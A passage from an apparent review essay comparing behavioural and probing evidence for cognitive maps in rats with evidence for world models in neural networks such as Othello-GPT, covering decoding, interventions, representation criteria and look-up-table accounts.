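| Delayed use of unrewarded experience | The learner acquired something before it had a reason to show it | A list of turns or a table of expected visits | Close a passage near the goal and see whether the learner changes an earlier choice at once |
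| Success in a changed environment | What it learned goes beyond the responses it practised | A landmark, a rule of thumb or overlap with memorised routes | Change the environment so that the rival gives the wrong answer |
| Decoding | An internal state carries information about a property | The state tracks something that usually goes with the property, or nothing uses the information | Try the probe on cases where the two come apart, then edit the state |
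| Intervention | The learner uses that state to produce the behaviour | The edit also changed something else | Predict the exact effect of many edits and check that other properties stay the same |
| Coherence across many histories | The learner treats different routes to the same situation alike | It sorts situations by something coarser, such as which moves are legal next | Compare longer continuations that only some of those situations allow |

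### Delayed use and changed environments

Blodgett's rats had learned something before they found food, but a table of expected visits explains their behaviour as well as a map does. A closed passage could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a rat has explored a maze where going left at the start leads to the goal in two moves and going right leads there in three. With a discount of 0.9, the table gives 0.9 expected visits to the goal for left and 0.81 for right. The experimenter lets the rat eat in the goal box, then carries it to the last stretch of the left route, where it finds the passage closed. Back at the start, a rat with a map should go right, while a rat with only the table should go left because it hasn't yet made a run that would correct the entry. If the rat replayed old runs in memory, it could correct the entry sooner, so going right would be evidence against only the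 simplest kind of table. The same test would work on a network, whether or not prediction error counts as reinforcement.

Neither success nor failure in a changed environment settles whether a navigator has a map. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a woman called Maha who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every corner out of habit in a city where that happens to lead to the school. If she had come home without them, she might still have had a perfect map and found the roads closed.

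Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of a cognitive map. This is true of any single journey, but rival explanations also make predictions, which can be tested on other journeys. If Maha only turns right out of habit, sending her to a different school should reveal this.

However, the change must make the suspected rule fail. Yetman cites work on BERT, an early language model, which tended to judge that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words. By this rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did well on common tests, where the rule usually works, and badly on a test where it doesn't. The original sunburst maze changed the paths but left the lamp beside the food's old location, so rats could still succeed by running towards the light. Memorised routes did not work when detours were forced, and the taxi models trained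 on shortest paths mostly failed that test.

### Decoding, intervention and coherence

The information in a hidden state has an exact measure. Let Z be a property, such as whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", and h the hidden state. Their mutual information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the two labels are equally likely, H(Z) is 1 bit, so when a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the hidden state carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

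The list of moves in an Othello game determines the whole board, so by this measure the list, or any copy of it, already carries all the information about every disc. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it. The information has to be in a form that the rest of the system can use, which is why researchers prefer simple probes.

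Even a simple probe may be detecting the wrong property. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes worked well until the researchers added negated versions of the statements, when accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. This could happen if a probe had learned, say, that "Paris" and "France" go together, since that is equally true in "Paris is not in France".

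An intervention can show that the system uses a state, but only if the edit leaves other information unchanged. Harding gives the example of a sentence with a missing verb, "The man with the children … at us". BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose researchers erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This may be because BERT uses that information, or because the edit damaged its analysis of the sentence's grammar. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give the same results before and after the edit.

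Nobody can check every other property an intervention might change, but researchers can predict an effect so specific that accidental damage is unlikely to produce it. The board edits in Othello-GPT were a good test of this kind because each one implied a particular set of legal moves. The predictions for stimulating a mouse's place cells were less specific, which left room for other explanations.

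Of the five, only coherence tests whether what the system has learned fits together. A rat that reaches the same arm from two different starts passes a very small test of this kind. For a network, researchers can compare thousands of histories. If the network treats different routes to one street corner alike, it is probably not storing each route separately, though it may be sorting corners only by which turns are legal there. Longer continuations, like those that Vafa and colleagues used, can reveal whether it is.

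A build-up of small errors can also cause a failure of coherence, and seems to have caused many of the random-walk taxi model's failures. It is therefore useful to read the state after each history before concluding that the map is incoherent.

### Which kind of thing a map is

In 1948, the year of Tolman's article on cognitive maps, MacCorquodale and Meehl distinguished two kinds of theoretical term: intervening variables, which only summarise relations between observable things, and hypothetical constructs, which posit something that may exist but that nobody has yet observed. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* explains that only hypothetical constructs have "surplus meaning" beyond the observations that led to them.

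A student's average mark is like an intervening variable. It summarises the marks, so there is no further question of whether it exists. A virus that doctors suspect of causing an outbreak is a hypothetical construct. They may infer it from the pattern of illness, but they could be wrong, or they could find it under a microscope. Hull's habit strength was close to an intervening variable, since he calculated it from the number of reinforced trials and a rate of learning.

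Tolman's map is harder to classify. In the sunburst experiment, he and his colleagues defined an expectation by the path a rat would take when its usual route was blocked, which makes the expectation an intervening variable. But when he describes the brain as turning incoming signals into a map, he sounds like he is making a claim about something inside the rat. Matsui and Yanagawa report that the psychologist Kurt Koffka complained that Tolman wanted his concepts to be real but had turned them into "mere fictitious constituents of a logical system".

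Their own reading treats the map as an instrument, but *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable* (2022) argues that Tolman was a realist all along and that both behaviourists and their opponents misread him. Both readings could be partly right, because Tolman changed his mind about the philosophy of science. Later users of the term haven't settled the matter either. *Attitudes and cognitive distances* deliberately defines a cognitive map minimally, as a representation of landmarks, their relative positions and the distances between them, but finds even this definition ambiguous because the meaning of "map" is unclear.

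An intervening variable is enough to describe the latent learning in Tolman's experiments, since one can say that a rat has learned the maze if it runs well as soon as it finds food. A wide map goes further because it implies that the rat stores relations between places. This construct became much more testable once O'Keefe and Nadel proposed where in the brain to look for it.

A probed board involves both kinds of term. The probe's output is an intervening variable, calculated from the hidden state by a formula that the researcher fitted. The board that the network is said to keep is a hypothetical construct. The hidden state exists, but that alone doesn't show that it functions as a board. If it does, then changing one disc in it, for example, should change the network's predicted legal moves to match the altered board, and the edits confirmed this.

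The word "board" also suggests things the edits didn't test, such as a single rule for flipping discs that applies everywhere. Othello-GPT seems to use many local rules instead. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* describes a similar problem with "response strength", a description of behaviour that psychologists often treat as an explanation of it. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with "world model". A researcher who has decoded a state has a description, and needs separate evidence for each of the other things the name implies.

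### When a state represents something

Harding offers three criteria for calling a pattern of activity a representation of a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe tests whether information can be decoded from the system's internal state. To test whether the system uses that information, a researcher erases it and checks whether the system does worse. A researcher can also take a case where the system makes a mistake, correct the state so that probes decode the true value, and check whether the system does better.

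Packard and McGaugh's cross-maze experiment meets these criteria only in part. They didn't record the relevant state, which would be hippocampal activity representing where the food is, and recordings from other rats show mainly that place cells carry information about the animal's own position. The evidence that the rats used such a state is better, since rats with a silenced hippocampus no longer went to the place on day 8. But lidocaine silences everything the hippocampus does, so it doesn't meet Harding's requirement to leave other information intact. For example, the rats might have lost track of which arm they had started from.

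Harding also distinguishes a wrong representation from a missing one. The rats with a silenced hippocampus had no preference between the arms, which suggests a missing representation. To show a wrong one, an experimenter would have to make the hippocampus signal the wrong arm and see the rat go there. The stimulated mice that licked too early or overshot the reward zone come closer to this than any of these rats.

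The evidence for Othello-GPT is stronger. Probes can decode the board state from the model's activations, and editing that state changes the model's predictions, which shows that the model uses it. After an edit, the encoded board no longer matches the real game, and the predictions follow the encoded board. This shows that misrepresentation is possible, although the researchers introduced the error themselves.

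The model probably also makes such errors on its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost matches a simple circuit for judging whether two things are the same. Where the network departs from the circuit, it is natural to say that it misrepresents two different things as the same, which can help explain its wrong answer. Similarly, Othello-GPT represents the wrong board whenever its later layers fail to correct the mistakes made by its local rules.

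A convincing test would be to find cases where Othello-GPT makes an illegal move, correct the board represented in its middle layers and see whether the move becomes legal. Researchers did something close to this with the taxi model. They strengthened the signal for its true position and its routes improved, but this meant boosting a weak signal rather than correcting a wrong one. Millière and Buckner describe an earlier example from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find the activity related to whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then modified that activity and improved the model's choice of verb form.

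Yetman would drop the third criterion because errors in a map don't by themselves explain success or failure. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who uses only highways, and someone who holds a perfect map upside down will get lost. This is a fair objection to using misrepresentation as an explanation, but Harding requires only that error be possible, and the Toronto map can be wrong.

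Their other disagreement matters more for networks. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, while Yetman thinks a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Under Harding's criteria, Othello-GPT represents the board for the task of predicting legal moves. The case would be stronger by Yetman's standard if the model could easily use the board for other tasks too, but the experiments that trained Othello models on new tasks give some reason to doubt that it could.

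### Look-up tables

Deflationary accounts try to explain a network's behaviour without assuming it has a map. According to the simplest, a language model is an enormous look-up table that matches inputs to outputs from its training data. Such a table can't go beyond its entries, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12.

Yetman's main evidence against this is the Othello-GPT model that handled an opening absent from its training data. This is weaker evidence against memorising fragments of games than against memorising whole games, because games with different openings can still produce many of the same disc patterns.

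In another experiment, in 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave a pretrained language model 60 examples that matched numerical colour codes to names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they matched codes to names at random. They then changed all the codes but kept the relations between the colours the same, somewhat like turning a colour wheel. The model had probably never seen these pairs, yet it did just as well, at 36 per cent. Although it was still wrong most of the time, memorised pairs would not explain this result.

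A more flexible table might. Suppose a translation program sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is not in its table, but it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that this explanation is still representational, because the program compares words with stored representations of their features. Yetman gives a similar reply to Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web, arguing that compressing text may be how a model forms representations.

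These replies work, but they imply that the program represents spelling but not cats. Showing that a network has some representations is therefore much easier than showing that it has a map, which must also capture how places or items relate to one another. A sceptic can accept Yetman's conclusion and still doubt that Llama-2 has a map of the world.

### World models and understanding

Some people go further and infer understanding from a world model. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and believes that such models understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, think that having a world model doesn't imply understanding, though they don't argue that AI systems are incapable of it.

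Their main example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first one. The dominoes along one path fall only if the computer finds a divisor. A system that tracked every domino could predict that none of these will fall. Its only explanation would be that no neighbouring domino ever hit them, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

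Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for example, is 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can check each step but struggle to see why the proof works. In physics, someone could picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

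One reply is that a better world model would include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no failure will ever count against the theory. This is a good objection to adding states after the fact, but a researcher can also name the state in advance. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model allows any simplified description of the world, including primality. One could train a probe to read primality from a model of the dominoes, test the probe on new numbers, and edit the represented state to see whether the model's predictions change.

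If the test succeeded, it would show that the model uses primality to predict the dominoes. The model might still be unable to identify primality as the explanation, so part of the argument would still hold. This distinction matters little for Tolman's question, since nobody needed to show that a rat could explain its route.

### How far rats and networks are alike

Writers in both literatures sometimes mistake the failure of a rival theory for proof of their own. In a memoir of Tolman, Ritchie (2024) credits his experiments with exposing confusion in the belief that learning requires reward, and vagueness in the idea that everything learned is a stimulus–response connection. Neither achievement shows that rats have maps. Yetman similarly argues from the failure of look-up tables that representations are the only serious contender, but a collection of local rules or a table of expected visits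 is neither a list of memorised answers nor a full map. Yetman does also look for evidence inside the network, which Tolman could not do with his rats.

Another shared mistake is to overlook a cue that could produce the same result as a map. In the sunburst maze the cue was the lamp, and in Blodgett and McCutchan's maze a rat could approach the reflective disc. For Llama-2's geography, a label for each place's country would produce much of the same result. Each cue normally coincides with the right location, so only a test that separates the two can show which one the learner relies on.

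People are also tempted to excuse failures. Millière and Buckner note that a system may be more capable than its performance suggests, but that anyone who blames a failure on circumstances needs independent evidence. Tolman risked making unsupported excuses when he blamed failures first on too little training and later on too much. The researchers who defended the taxi model's map had better grounds for their explanation, because they could strengthen the model's weak signal for its position and test whether that weakness had caused the failures.

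This was possible because the researchers had access to every number in the network. They could also run the same input through two exact copies of it and change a single vector in one, so any difference in the output had to come from the edit. A rat is never in exactly the same state on its second trial, so experimenters have to compare groups of rats and hope that the groups are similar.

However, a thousand tests on exact copies of one trained network are like a thousand tests on one rat. We can learn from them precisely what that network does, but another network with different starting weights or training data may do something else. Studies that train several networks, such as Yuan and Søgaard's, are therefore more useful than they might seem, given their less precise tests.

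The same behaviour can also mean different things in a rat and a network. Millière and Buckner observe that psychological tests rely on assumptions about the subject. GPT-3, an early language model, matched nine-year-olds on stories about what other people believe, but it did much worse after small changes to the stories. Taking a new route is better evidence of a map in a rat that may have made only a dozen runs than in a taxi model trained on millions of journeys. But researchers can search a network's training data, while a rat may have learned something that nobody noticed.

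Experimenters can make a rat hungry or thirsty, which changes what it wants without teaching it anything new about the maze. This is an advantage over work with language models, where the nearest equivalent is usually a new question. The model may fail because it doesn't understand the question or hasn't practised answering it.

Finally, a probe can test only for the labels the researcher chooses. The sunburst maze, by contrast, gave rats 18 paths, and in later versions they often chose the ones next to the old route, which neither side had predicted. A probe for black and white discs cannot show that Othello-GPT sorts them in some other way. Guessing which labels to try is much harder with a language model, which has learned from text about nearly everything.
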